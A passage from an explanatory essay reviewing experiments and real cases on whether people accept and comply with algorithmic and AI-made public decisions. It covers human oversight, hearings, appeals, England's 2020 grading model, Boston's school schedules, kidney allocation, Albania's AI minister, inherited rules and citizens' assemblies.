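Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, varied the official's role more finely. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online work platform and asked them about police searches, school admissions and refugee placement. Each person read about one of four arrangements in all three settings. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the procedure was and how accurate they expected its predictions to be.

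| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who uses an algorithm and always makes her own analysis too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official who usually just follows the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People thought the procedure fairest when an official used the algorithm and also did her own analysis, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. They rated it about equally fair whether the official usually followed the algorithm or did all the work herself. The highest and lowest ratings differed by little more than half a point, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint.

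Expected accuracy explains much of the advantage of using both a person and an algorithm, since people expected fewer mistakes from two analyses than from one. But the penalty for using the algorithm alone hardly changed when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for expected accuracy. So people seem to object partly to the absence of a person, and proving that the AI system's plan works wouldn't fully answer their objections.

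Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. In two experiments, 7,651 participants judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. They thought an algorithm less fair than a human, but the difference disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm and made the final decision, even if she barely scrutinised its recommendation. However, while the gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, it closed only partly in other groups, perhaps because some people find a judge's involvement less reassuring.

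Disclosing that an algorithm was involved doesn't seem to undo the benefit of involving a person. *AI in the Public Eye* describes an experiment in which 932 Finnish civil servants considered automated assessments of need in child welfare. They thought the decisions considerably more legitimate when the authority disclosed the algorithm and when a human took part. However, civil servants may be easier to reassure than the families they assess.

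In all of these experiments, the humans involved in the decision are officials or judges, and the people affected take no part. The results therefore support keeping a person in charge of the AI system, but they don't show that the people affected should have a say, for example through a town meeting.

### Cost, accuracy and the kind of decision

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 people in the UK to choose between pairs of systems for handling work visas and parking permits. This was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features to estimate how much each affects people's choices. Every system used AI, and the human share of the decision ranged from 0% to 75%.

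Cost and accuracy mattered more to people than human involvement. They slightly preferred the systems with the most human involvement for visas and for parking permits that depended simply on where the applicant lived. Human involvement made even less difference to how fair they thought the systems were. It also did little to make them more tolerant of errors or secrecy.

The size of these effects depends partly on the options people were given. The algorithm's accuracy ranged from 80% to 99%, and the cost of a visa application from £10 to £1,000. Cost varied a hundredfold, so it isn't surprising that it mattered more than how much of the work a clerk did. None of the options left the whole decision to people, so the experiment can't show how much support a town would lose by introducing AI.

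Surprisingly, when parking permits depended on applicants' needs and caring responsibilities, which gave officials a lot of discretion, people preferred officials to make only 25% of the decision. They may have worried that officials would favour some applicants over others.

In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) analysed a November 2024 survey of 987 people in the UK and 2,157 in Japan. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI in routine administrative tasks was 2.72 in the UK and 3.08 in Japan. For complex tasks, it fell to 2.23 and 2.75. Pickering and colleagues describe people in both countries as relatively open to AI doing routine work, but the UK average for routine tasks is below the scale's midpoint of 3.

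The two results may be compatible. People asked about "complex tasks" can imagine something alarming, while Horvath's respondents knew what the permit was for and how often the algorithm made mistakes. Lünich and colleagues noticed a similar contrast in Germany. Only about 15% of people in one survey favoured using AI in political decisions, but Lünich's own respondents raised few objections to using it to site wind turbines.

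In the drought town, checking meter readings against a timetable is routine, but residents would be voting on questions that aren't, such as whether vegetables matter more than lawns. People may therefore accept an AI system that applies the watering rule more readily than one that writes it.

### Does a hearing before an AI system help?

If people dislike AI decisions because they feel shut out, a chance to speak should help. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* by asking people about human and AI judges in cases about a consumer refund, bail and a prison sentence. People thought the human judges were fairer. Giving the parties a hearing narrowed the gap, and so did making the AI judge's decisions easier to interpret. In some circumstances, people thought a robot court was no less fair than a human one. Chen and colleagues suggest in a preprint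 of the article that it may be possible to eliminate the gap.

A hearing can make any judge, human or AI, seem fairer. An AI judge that holds one might seem as fair as a human judge who doesn't, but less fair than a human judge who does. If so, a council that replaces people with an AI system would have to give residents more of a say than before to seem as fair as it used to.

A lack of voice doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. According to Chen and colleagues, people doubted the AI judge's accuracy and thoroughness more than they doubted that the parties had a chance to speak or that the judge understood them. The hearing may have helped partly by suggesting that the judge had looked at the case properly.

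An AI system has an advantage as a listener because it could take submissions from everybody. If half the town sent in their views, instead of the one resident in ten assumed earlier, and the effect on each person were the same, compliance would rise by about 6 points instead of little more than 1. That would justify a hearing that uses resources worth 5 points. But it is unknown whether people would get as much from addressing a machine.

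### Do people want an appeal only to correct mistakes?

If people value procedures only for catching errors, they should care less about procedures as AI systems make fewer errors. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this with 1,919 American job seekers. Each chose eight times between two systems for screening applications, which differed in who decided, how often they rejected qualified applicants, and what applicants could do about a rejection. The table shows how much each change to a system raised the chance that someone would choose it.

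| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from the AI system | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides among applicants the AI system lets through | 25.7 points |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review their case | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
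| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

On average, people valued human involvement about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. This is the same kind of trade-off as the one between the residents' weaker plan and the AI system's better one, and it suggests that many people would give up a good deal of quality to keep a person involved.

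The main test concerned appeals, meaning the right to a human review after rejection. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all justified appeals succeed. Out of 100 qualified applicants, appeals would then rescue 5 if the system wrongly rejected 10%, and 15 if it wrongly rejected 30%. Sparing 20 applicants a wrongful rejection was worth about 28 points, so people who wanted appeals only to correct mistakes should have valued them about 14 points more in the least accurate systems, where appeals would rescue 10 more applicants. Wang and colleagues found that the value of an appeal hardly changed with accuracy, and their results make a change of more than 3 points unlikely.

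They think this shows that applicants may value procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps because an appeal signals respect. Another possible explanation is that applicants doubted appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes. They may also have decided quickly by counting attractive features, without thinking about how one affected another. Judging by their pay, they spent about five minutes on the whole survey, though 92% noticed that the error rate varied.

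Wang and colleagues found that an appeal was, if anything, worth slightly less when the AI system decided alone than when a human was involved. It should have been worth more if appeals mainly made up for the lack of a human.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) found that most participants in an experiment preferred an algorithm to a human for redistributing income. An earlier version of the paper put the share at over 60% and found that worries about human bias didn't explain the preference. Yet the same participants thought better of the decisions humans made. A town's residents might therefore vote to let an AI system allocate their water and still resent the allocation.

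People's reactions also depended on the decision itself. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), participants were satisfied with any division that followed some principle of fairness, even one they didn't share, but reacted very badly to divisions that followed none. This could be a problem if an AI system found that it could save the most water by giving one street two nights and the next street four, because of soil and pipe pressure. Residents who saw no principle in that might find three nights for everyone much easier to accept, even if it saved less.

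Hermstrüwer and Langenbach list several other cases where people favored the algorithm. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students thought an algorithm fairer and less biased than an admissions committee. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers. So people may welcome a machine when they distrust the humans it would replace. If residents think the council looks after its friends, letting the council revise the AI system's plan could make the plan less acceptable to them.

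### From opinions to sprinklers

None of these experiments gave people a rule and observed whether they followed it. Chen and colleagues suggest that robot judges could weaken compliance with the law, but they infer this from earlier research on why people obey human authorities. The policing trials showed that this research is weakest on compliance.

People's opinion of a system can also differ from what they plan to do about it. On a five-point scale, the job seekers in the study by Wang and colleagues rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway, presumably because they needed a job.

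In the largest gap in fairness ratings that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found, an official who always checked the algorithm scored 0.56 points more than the algorithm alone, or roughly 0.36 standard deviations. To illustrate what this could mean for compliance, suppose that residents' willingness to follow the watering rule follows a bell curve and that 60% are willing enough to comply. If willingness rose by 0.36 standard deviations, compliance would reach about 73%. If half of the effect were lost between fairness and acceptance, and half of the rest between acceptance and behaviour, compliance would reach only about 63%.

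Either way, the gain would go to the AI system's plan, because it comes from an official checking that plan. At 63% compliance the AI system's plan is worth 63, slightly more than the residents' plan at 75% compliance, which was worth 62.5. A conscientious official could therefore be enough to reverse the break-even model's result, if her time costs almost nothing.

Most of the people in these experiments also had much weaker AI in mind than the systems of late 2026. The EU budget and permit experiments date from 2019, and the wind-power experiment took place a few months before ChatGPT's release. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected an algorithm to be about as accurate as an official. People who have since watched AI systems do difficult work may expect more of them, but may also fear them more. In the survey by Pickering and colleagues, people who found AI frightening supported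 it less.

Better performance may not be enough to close the gap. The job seekers' preference for human involvement was no weaker when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 30%. But 10% is still a high error rate, and people might stop asking for a human if mistakes became rare.

Economists could test compliance directly by adapting the voting experiment at Brown. They could replace the computer that chose at random with an AI system that picks whichever rule would earn the group the most, tell the players so, and see whether they cooperate as much as players who voted for the same rule.

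## Have algorithmic decisions made without public participation held up in practice?

Governments have used algorithms to grade students, timetable schools and allocate kidneys, and people who disliked the results could act on their objections, not just report them in a survey. In the two best-known failures, in England and Boston, protests ended the policy within about two weeks. But the authorities in both places had consulted thousands of people first. The failures support the acceptance argument only if people objected because they lacked a say, and not just because the result hurt them or was wrong.

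### England's exam grades

In March 2020, the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic and told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to award grades without them. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades, relying heavily on each school's past results, so that the class of 2020 wouldn't do much better than earlier ones.

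According to Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), 12,623 people and organisations answered its consultation that April. Of those who gave a view, 89% agreed with the aims of adjusting grades statistically, but only 54% thought relying on schools' past results was likely to be fairest. Among students in Year 11 or above, the age group waiting for grades, 41% agreed and 50% disagreed. These students sent only 7% of the responses, while teachers and parents sent nearly two-thirds. One teacher worried that the model would penalise strong students for the "poor performance of their predecessors". Ofqual still adopted most of its proposals.

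Students received their A-level grades, which decide university places, on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the grades teachers submitted, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. After four days of protest, the government dropped the model, and each student got the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

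That solution makes it hard to tell what students had objected to. They had no more say over the grades their teachers gave them than over the model's grades. But many grades rose and none fell, so students who cared only about their results would also have stopped protesting.

Taylor, Ofqual's chair, offered another explanation in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*. He thought that people easily believe a policy is fair overall but change their minds once it affects them. He also thought a better algorithm wouldn't have made the grades much more acceptable, because students had no chance to show what they could do in an exam. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had withdrawn similar models. Taylor had an interest in this explanation, since it puts more of the blame on the task than on Ofqual's work, and the chair of the House of Commons Education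 Committee described his case as a denial of responsibility.

Ordinary years give him some support. One exam board told the consultation that students' earlier attainment is a well-established guide to setting standards. Students have no part in that, and they don't usually march against it. But they do sit an exam, which gives them process control in Thibaut and Walker's sense, because they supply the evidence for their own grades. A council could offer something similar, without holding a vote, by letting households contest a watering fine.

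Students have also rebelled against grades that people set. In 2002, an English exam board raised the marks needed for some A-level grades at a late stage to stop results from rising too much. After schools complained, an inquiry led to better grades for almost 2,000 students, and the regulator's chair lost his job. Those students had process control because they had sat their exams, but this doesn't prevent a revolt when people think officials have taken away something they earned.

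### Boston's school start times

In 2017, Boston's school district asked a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to plan its bus routes and school hours with an algorithm. The district wanted teenagers to start later, young children to get home earlier, and pupils of all races to have an equal share of the best hours. In the fullest account, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman reports that the district consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff and held 17 community meetings, but didn't make clear how the new hours would change each family's day.

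Boston's School Committee unanimously approved the change in school start times, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*. The district then published each school's hours on a Thursday night in December. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 84% of the city's 125 schools would have new hours. One of them would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017).

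More than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the plan, and five city councillors asked the committee to delay it. The district dropped the new hours on 22 December, about two weeks after publishing them.

Some of the complaints were about having no say. QUEST, a parents' group, collected press reports in which parents said they felt "blind-sided" and wanted the district to involve them and rely less on an algorithm. Other complaints were about the hours themselves. In WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, one father said a 2 o'clock finish would make it very hard for his wife to return to work.

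The MIT team noticed that most of the protesters came from wealthier areas. The plan would have given about 54% of each major racial group a start between 8 and 9, while under the old hours the highest share in any group was 39%, among white pupils. But the civil rights organisation NAACP also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer families had less room to rearrange their days, so the opposition can't be dismissed as well-off parents defending a privilege.

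The bus routes are a useful comparison because the same team produced them in the same year. The district kept them, eliminating nearly 50 routes and saving an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. If parents had objected mainly to the use of an algorithm, or to having no vote on its output, they should have fought the routes too. Most families probably noticed little difference. But parents may expect more of a say in when their children get up than in the path of a bus, so exclusion could still have made the anger worse.

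Changes to school hours can provoke the same opposition when no algorithm is involved. In Fairfax County, Virginia, the school board rejected later high school hours in 2009 after many parents objected, then adopted them in 2014 after another round of community meetings. The meetings may not be the only reason the later plan was adopted, since it moved high schools by less than an hour, while Boston's plan moved some schools by two hours.

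### The kidney formula

About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a donated kidney, and a formula ranks them whenever one becomes available. *Voices in the Code* (David Robinson, 2022) describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates rewrote the formula between 2004 and 2014. The book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, calls the process relatively inclusive.

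An early proposal would have favoured the patients who stood to gain the most extra years of life from a kidney transplant. This would have saved more years of life in total but put many older patients at a disadvantage. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, Robinson thinks that public input produced more agreement on a fair process, but that legal and political authorities limited what participants could choose and blocked this proposal. The final formula kept a small part of the idea by giving the 20% of adult patients likely to live longest after a transplant priority for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest.

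The formula took effect in 2014 and is still in use, with revisions. In 2023, for example, the transplant authorities made hospitals correct the waiting times of Black patients whom a race-adjusted kidney test had put at a disadvantage.

Of the four cases, this one best supports participation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a say. The long debate also changed the formula, so older patients had less reason to oppose the final version than the early one. Few patients could disobey the formula anyway, because someone far down the list can't take a kidney out of turn.

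The organisations that distribute organs can depart from the formula, and they increasingly do. The New York Times reported in 2025 that they had skipped patients on the waiting lists in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times as often as a few years earlier. They often say they are trying to place an organ before it spoils, so the skipping may have little to do with legitimacy. But ten years of consultation evidently didn't ensure that the people applying the formula would follow it.

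A human committee making similar choices also met strong opposition. In the early 1960s, when Seattle had too few dialysis machines, a small panel of local citizens chose which patients got treatment, and critics attacked it for weighing factors such as income and churchgoing. The problem largely disappeared after 1972, when Congress agreed to pay for almost everyone's dialysis and patients no longer had to be turned away so that others could be treated.

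### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella the minister for public procurement, apparently without consulting the public. He promised that it would award all government contracts and that these would be completely free of corruption, but the government had given no details of human oversight, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The opposition called the appointment "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional", as MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports, and people on social media joked that in Albania even Diella would be corrupt.

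Later critics focused on the people behind Diella. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called the system a smokescreen for embezzlement. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relayed a report by a network of investigative journalists that the agency that built Diella was under investigation for rigged tenders.

By November 2026, the project had survived, but Rama described it more modestly. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) covered the launch of a new procurement model on 17 November. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents under this model (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni. He expected losing bidders to want to check "every single page of the process" and promised they could do so by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

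It is too early to treat Albania as evidence either way. Critics objected mostly to the appointment's legality and the government's motives, and they began before any firm could have lost a contract because of Diella. Human officials had awarded contracts amid scandal for years, so people who distrusted Diella did not necessarily want a vote on tenders. Better evidence will come when a firm loses a large contract and has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

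### Unelected bodies that people put up with

People often go along with decisions they had no part in, including those of central banks and courts. For example, a Bank of England committee sets an interest rate that can add hundreds of pounds a month to a family's mortgage. Borrowers have no vote on the rate, and they complain about it, but they rarely try to overturn the decision.

People also can't disobey the Bank's decision, since a borrower doesn't get to choose its rate. Central banks therefore show only that people will tolerate an unelected decision-maker, while a watering rule also needs people to obey it. Courts are a closer comparison, because someone who loses a case can refuse to pay. But each side gets a hearing, and the state can seize the loser's property. When the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many southern officials resisted for years, and in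 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to get nine Black students into a high school.

Courts and central banks also answer to elected bodies, at least indirectly. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and Parliament could take back the independence it granted the Bank in 1998. Legislatures can rewrite most of the laws that courts apply, though constitutional rulings are much harder to undo. This reply defends participation as a general principle, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the two water plans. If voters can replace the council, and the council can replace the AI system, residents of the second town also have this indirect control.

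Some authoritarian governments offer much less public participation and still appear popular. Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel found in *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020) that satisfaction with China's central government rose from 86% in 2003 to 93% in 2016, while incomes grew quickly. This looks like Scharpf's output legitimacy, in which people support a government because it solves their problems.

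However, people may not tell an interviewer what they think of an authoritarian government. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick later asked people only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hides individual answers. Support for the Communist Party was above 90% when they asked directly and between 50% and 70% with this method. That is still a lot of support for rulers nobody elected, but fear clearly inflates the usual figures. Support that depends on results may also fade when results get worse.

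In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans don't want to take part in politics at all. They thought people mainly want decision-makers who aren't out for themselves, and want to be able to step in if something goes badly wrong. Rama made a similar case for Diella, saying that it "has no personal interests". The reports about its makers suggest that this may not reassure people for long, because they can still suspect whoever built the system and gives it instructions.

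Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's own survey also limits the argument, since only about 31% of respondents thought government would run better if independent experts made the decisions. In a 2010 study, Michael Neblo and colleagues found that people who disliked ordinary politics were often keen to join a serious discussion with their member of Congress. Some people who seem indifferent may therefore be disgusted with the kinds of participation available to them.

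### When people resisted

Four conditions might explain why people fought some of these decisions but not others. The table's entries are rough judgements made with hindsight.

| Decision | Visible losers | Organised opponents | Named official to blame | Politicians or officials could quickly reverse it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's grades | Many | Formed within days | Yes | Yes | Withdrawn after 4 days |
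| Boston's school hours | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes | Withdrawn after about two weeks |
| Boston's bus routes | Few | No | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Final kidney formula | Some | Yes | Hardly | No | Kept and revised |
| Albania's AI minister | None yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept, with a more modest role |
| Bank of England rates | Many | Few | Yes | No | Usually stand |

Whether people can see who loses seems to matter most. England and Boston had consulted people on general aims, which didn't show who would lose, and the protests began once everybody could look up their own grade or school. The Boston district already knew from a survey that parents at every school disagreed about the hours they wanted, so any plan would have disappointed many of them.

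But a decision that leaves some people worse off isn't always reversed, as interest rates show. Protesters against the exam grades and the school hours could put pressure on a minister and a superintendent, who could each abandon the decision in a day. The government can't normally overrule the Bank of England, so protesting outside the Treasury about interest rates is less worthwhile.

Organisation mattered too, though it didn't have to exist beforehand. According to Taylor, all the teaching unions had supported Ofqual's approach. Students organised without them, probably because hundreds of thousands of families got bad or worrying news on the same morning. People whom an employer's AI system rejects one at a time don't have that shared event to organise around.

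Blaming a named official seems to be more a result of resistance than a cause of it. *The algorithm will screw you* (Heaton, Nichele and colleagues, 2023) studied 18,239 tweets about the grades and found that many blamed the algorithm itself. Blame for the government and Ofqual became more common over time. Later tweets, posted after the protesters had won, more often singled out people such as the prime minister, Boris Johnson, even as he blamed a "mutant algorithm".

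Six decisions are far too few to test four conditions, and four of the six were included because they made the news. Governments use many algorithms that nobody has protested, so resistance looks more common in the well-known cases than it is overall.

The AI system's water plan would be fairly vulnerable to a public revolt. Gardeners would know exactly which watering nights they had lost, the whole town would find out at once, and the council could cancel the plan at its next meeting. The council could make a revolt less likely by introducing the limits one district at a time, or by handing the plan to a water board that it can't easily overrule. Neither change would give residents more say or stop them from breaking the limits by running their sprinklers in the middle of the night.

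## How much participation does acceptance require?

Even if taking part makes people readier to obey, the acceptance argument might justify very little participation. It certainly doesn't require everyone to decide everything. A resident who spent two hours on each of 200 council decisions a year would give up ten working weeks. Participation can improve compliance only when a decision requires people to do something, and many of those decisions, such as where to lay a pipe, would require nothing of her afterwards.

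A town could reduce participation by holding one large vote instead of many small ones, voting once and keeping the rule for decades, or letting a few residents decide for the rest. Each of these seems to weaken the effect.

### From four people to a town

In *Group size, signaling and the effect of democracy*, Jensen and Markussen (2021) had groups of two, four or ten people vote on the payoffs of a game much like the one at Brown. Randomly matched pairs then played it. Voting increased cooperation in groups of every size, but Markussen and Tyran report that the effect was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. It also faded sooner in larger groups.

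Jensen and Markussen explain this with a model in which some people are selfish, while others cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. The most public-spirited people use their votes to show that they exist, which persuades more cautious people to cooperate too.

A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows why this works less well in larger groups. Suppose each person is equally likely to vote for or against a fine, and one supporter sees it pass. In a group of two where both must agree, she knows her partner voted for it. In a group of four where three votes are needed, there is a 75% chance that any particular partner did. In a group of ten where six votes are needed, the chance is 64%, not far above the 50% she would have guessed without a vote.

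A town publishes the vote count, so a resident who didn't know what her neighbours thought could still learn a lot from a 70% majority.

At Brown, information about other people's votes seemed to explain only about a fifth of the difference in effect between chosen and imposed fines. If most of the effect came from people feeling bound by their own choice, we might expect it to persist in larger groups. Perhaps this signalling matters more than the Brown estimate suggests, or perhaps people feel less bound by a choice they shared with nine others. If they do feel less bound, a referendum with thousands of voters would do badly both at signalling and at making people feel bound.

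The 18-point gain in cooperation at Brown came from groups of four. The residents' weaker water plan needs about 12 points to break even, so at least two-thirds of that gain would have to remain in a whole town. Nobody knows how much would. Markussen and Tyran cite experiments in which groups of 100 cooperated as well as small ones, but those experiments concern cooperation in general, not the extra cooperation that a vote produces.

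A council could try to keep the groups small by letting each street choose its own watering nights. That might make neighbours feel bound to one another, but somebody would still have to decide how much water the whole town could use, and the gardener objects to that limit.

### Rules that people inherit

Most people live under laws they never voted on, because the vote took place before they were born or moved in. Langenbach and Tausch (2017), in *Inherited Institutions*, tested whether a vote still helps under those conditions. They recruited 300 people in Bonn, mostly students, and used the same game and mild fine as Gallier.

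Half of the participants formed a first generation. Some of their groups voted on whether to have the fine, and a random draw decided for the others. Each group in the second generation then inherited the arrangement of one earlier group. Its members learned whether a vote or a draw had decided this, but not how much the earlier group had contributed. The table shows average contributions, out of a possible 20 units.

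| | A vote decided | A random draw decided |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, with the fine | 14.33 | 10.05 |
| Second generation, with the fine | 10.94 | 10.45 |
| First generation, without the fine | 4.03 | 8.10 |
| Second generation, without the fine | 4.70 | 7.93 |

People who had voted in the fine contributed about 4 units more than people who got it by chance. Among people who inherited the fine, that difference almost disappeared. Langenbach and Tausch conclude that people have to take part themselves, and that democratic institutions therefore need constant renewal.

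The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Part of the first generation's advantage was a selection effect, because groups that adopted the fine contained more of its supporters. Supporters contributed 15.8 units under the fine, while opponents contributed 9.8. The researchers assigned the heirs at random, which removed the selection effect whatever the heirs thought of the vote, so part of the advantage that disappeared was not a benefit of voting. The estimate for the heirs is also imprecise, being compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.5 units to a gain of about 4.5. A gain of that size would be as large as the first generation's advantage.

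Rejection had a more lasting effect. People who inherited a vote by strangers against the fine contributed 4.70 units, compared with 7.93 when the fine was left out by chance, even though the vote gave them no information about their own group. They also tended to expect less from one another. Langenbach and Tausch suggest that people may pay more attention to bad news about others than to good news.

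This matters for anyone who hopes to establish an AI-run order with a single referendum. Suppose everyone in the drought town votes once on a watering rule, and the 18-point gain from Brown applies in full, but only to people who voted. If 5% of residents leave each year and newcomers replace them, after eight years only about two-thirds of residents will have voted. The average gain will have fallen to 12 points, about the minimum the residents' plan needs. Around then, the town would have to hold and pay for another vote, and residents might reject the rule.

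A referendum on handing decisions to an AI system would probably achieve even less. The heirs in Bonn at least lived under the rule their predecessors had chosen. Citizens who voted to let an AI system govern would have chosen who makes the rules, but not the rules themselves, such as next summer's watering limit. The Hamburg experiment gives some hope that choosing the rule-maker can help, because people who had opposed the fine seemed to cooperate more when an elected leader introduced it than when a computer did. But those people had just taken part in the election, and the grandchildren of the referendum's voters would have had no part in the referendum.

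People who inherit a rule in real life have some advantages over those who inherited one in the Bonn experiment, which had a single round and no contact between generations. Newcomers to a town can see that their neighbours' sprinklers are off and may copy them, so a vote could keep helping through the habits it started. Newcomers can also usually repeal a rule, which nobody in the experiment could do, and someone who could repeal a rule but doesn't may feel that she has accepted it. If the power to repeal is what keeps old laws acceptable, a founding referendum that permanently handed over authority would remove that reason for accepting them.

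### Sixty people deciding for everyone else

A citizens' assembly brings together dozens or hundreds of randomly chosen people to hear experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. It takes up far less of the public's time than a town meeting, but nearly everyone is left out, so it can increase compliance only if people who didn't take part accept its recommendations.

The effect of a citizens' assembly on public support seems to depend heavily on what the government does with its recommendations. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, asked 3,102 people in Belgium about an imaginary assembly on transport. In different versions, the government adopted all, some or none of the assembly's recommendations, or made policy without an assembly. People then judged the government, the process and the result. Governments that adopted all the recommendations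 tended to get more support than those that decided alone, and governments that adopted none tended to get less.

A survey experiment in Ireland, which has held several national citizens' assemblies, also found that an assembly made people more willing to accept decisions they disliked, but only when its recommendations became law.

Governments often don't carry out all of an assembly's recommendations. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 assemblies, in which governments carried out all of the recommendations from about 40% of assemblies, some from 50% and none from 10%.

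This is awkward for a council that wants an assembly to endorse the AI system's plan, because the assembly can help only if the council is willing to let it overrule the system. If the assembly freely endorses the plan, a 5-point rise in compliance is enough, as with a hearing. If it prefers a plan as weak as the residents' one, the council must either adopt that plan and raise compliance by 12 points, or ignore it and perhaps lose support it would otherwise have had.

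As with other procedures, people also judge assemblies largely by whether they like the recommendations.

### Does it help if the members are like me?

People might trust an assembly they didn't attend because its members resemble them. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* summarises a survey in Northern Ireland, where an assembly had discussed the region's constitutional future. Many respondents saw the members as people like themselves, far more than they did politicians. Those who saw the members this way were more likely to think the assembly legitimate. But people who approve of an assembly for some other reason may also be more likely to say its members are like them.

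An experiment during Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly tested the idea more directly. Researchers told most of about 2,250 residents one of six true facts about the assembly's 60 members, such as that 40% had a master's degree, compared with 30% of the population. They told the rest nothing about the members. On average, none of the facts clearly changed how willing people were to accept the assembly's recommendations, which stayed at about 6 out of 10. People also didn't become more willing when they learned that their own group had its fair share of seats.

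Some groups did react. People who had been sceptical of the assembly were more willing to accept its recommendations (6.4 against 5.9) when they read that it had the same share of Luxembourg nationals as the population. Some people who had favoured it became less willing when they read that its membership was lopsided. Highly educated people were almost a point less willing when they learned that it had too few members with little education, even though the under-represented group was not their own. But the researchers made many such comparisons in fairly small groups, so a few of these differences may be due to chance.

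The two studies might be consistent if "people like me" mainly means people who aren't politicians. In that case, an assembly could win acceptance without matching the population exactly. The council wouldn't need to make sure it included a gardener, although the gardener might disagree.

### Being heard and hearing others

Assemblies usually have no more than 100 to 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Suyash Fulay and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to reproduce some of the benefits of assemblies more cheaply. Their system has two parts, which they tested separately and together.

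The first part is a 45-minute spoken interview in which an AI system asks someone about her life and her views on work-related policies. The system can interview many people at once, and the researchers collected more than 90 interviews in two days. The second part displays other people's interviews. Each person appears as a small figure, placed according to the AI system's prediction of how strongly she supports a proposal. Users can click on a figure to read about her background and hear her describe her experiences in her own voice. Users had to look at three people with low, medium and high support before going on.

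The researchers randomly assigned 181 Americans to the interview, the display, both or neither. All of them voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and were then told that each decision had gone against them. The researchers had invented the decisions so that every participant would lose.

The table shows the estimated effects in standard deviations, compared with people who got neither part.

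| | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Stated willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The interview made people feel heard, but it had no clear effect on their trust or willingness to comply. The display greatly increased trust and may have made people somewhat more willing to comply (p = 0.06). If these results hold up, losers may care more about learning why other people disagreed with them than about stating their own case, which is not what the research on voice alone would suggest.

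People who had both the interview and the display trusted the process less than people who had only the display. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so they took the defeat harder. If so, a council that interviewed every resident about the water plan and then adopted it unchanged could gain less trust than it had hoped. The size of the difference is very uncertain, though, because each group had only 42 to 48 people.

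It is also unclear which feature of the display helped. It included recordings of other people's experiences and showed how opinion was spread across the group, while people without it saw little more than the result. Some of those without it later told interviewers that they suspected the process was rigged or wanted to know the reasons for the decision. A clear breakdown of the vote might have reassured them almost as well as the recordings, which users played for about six minutes on average.

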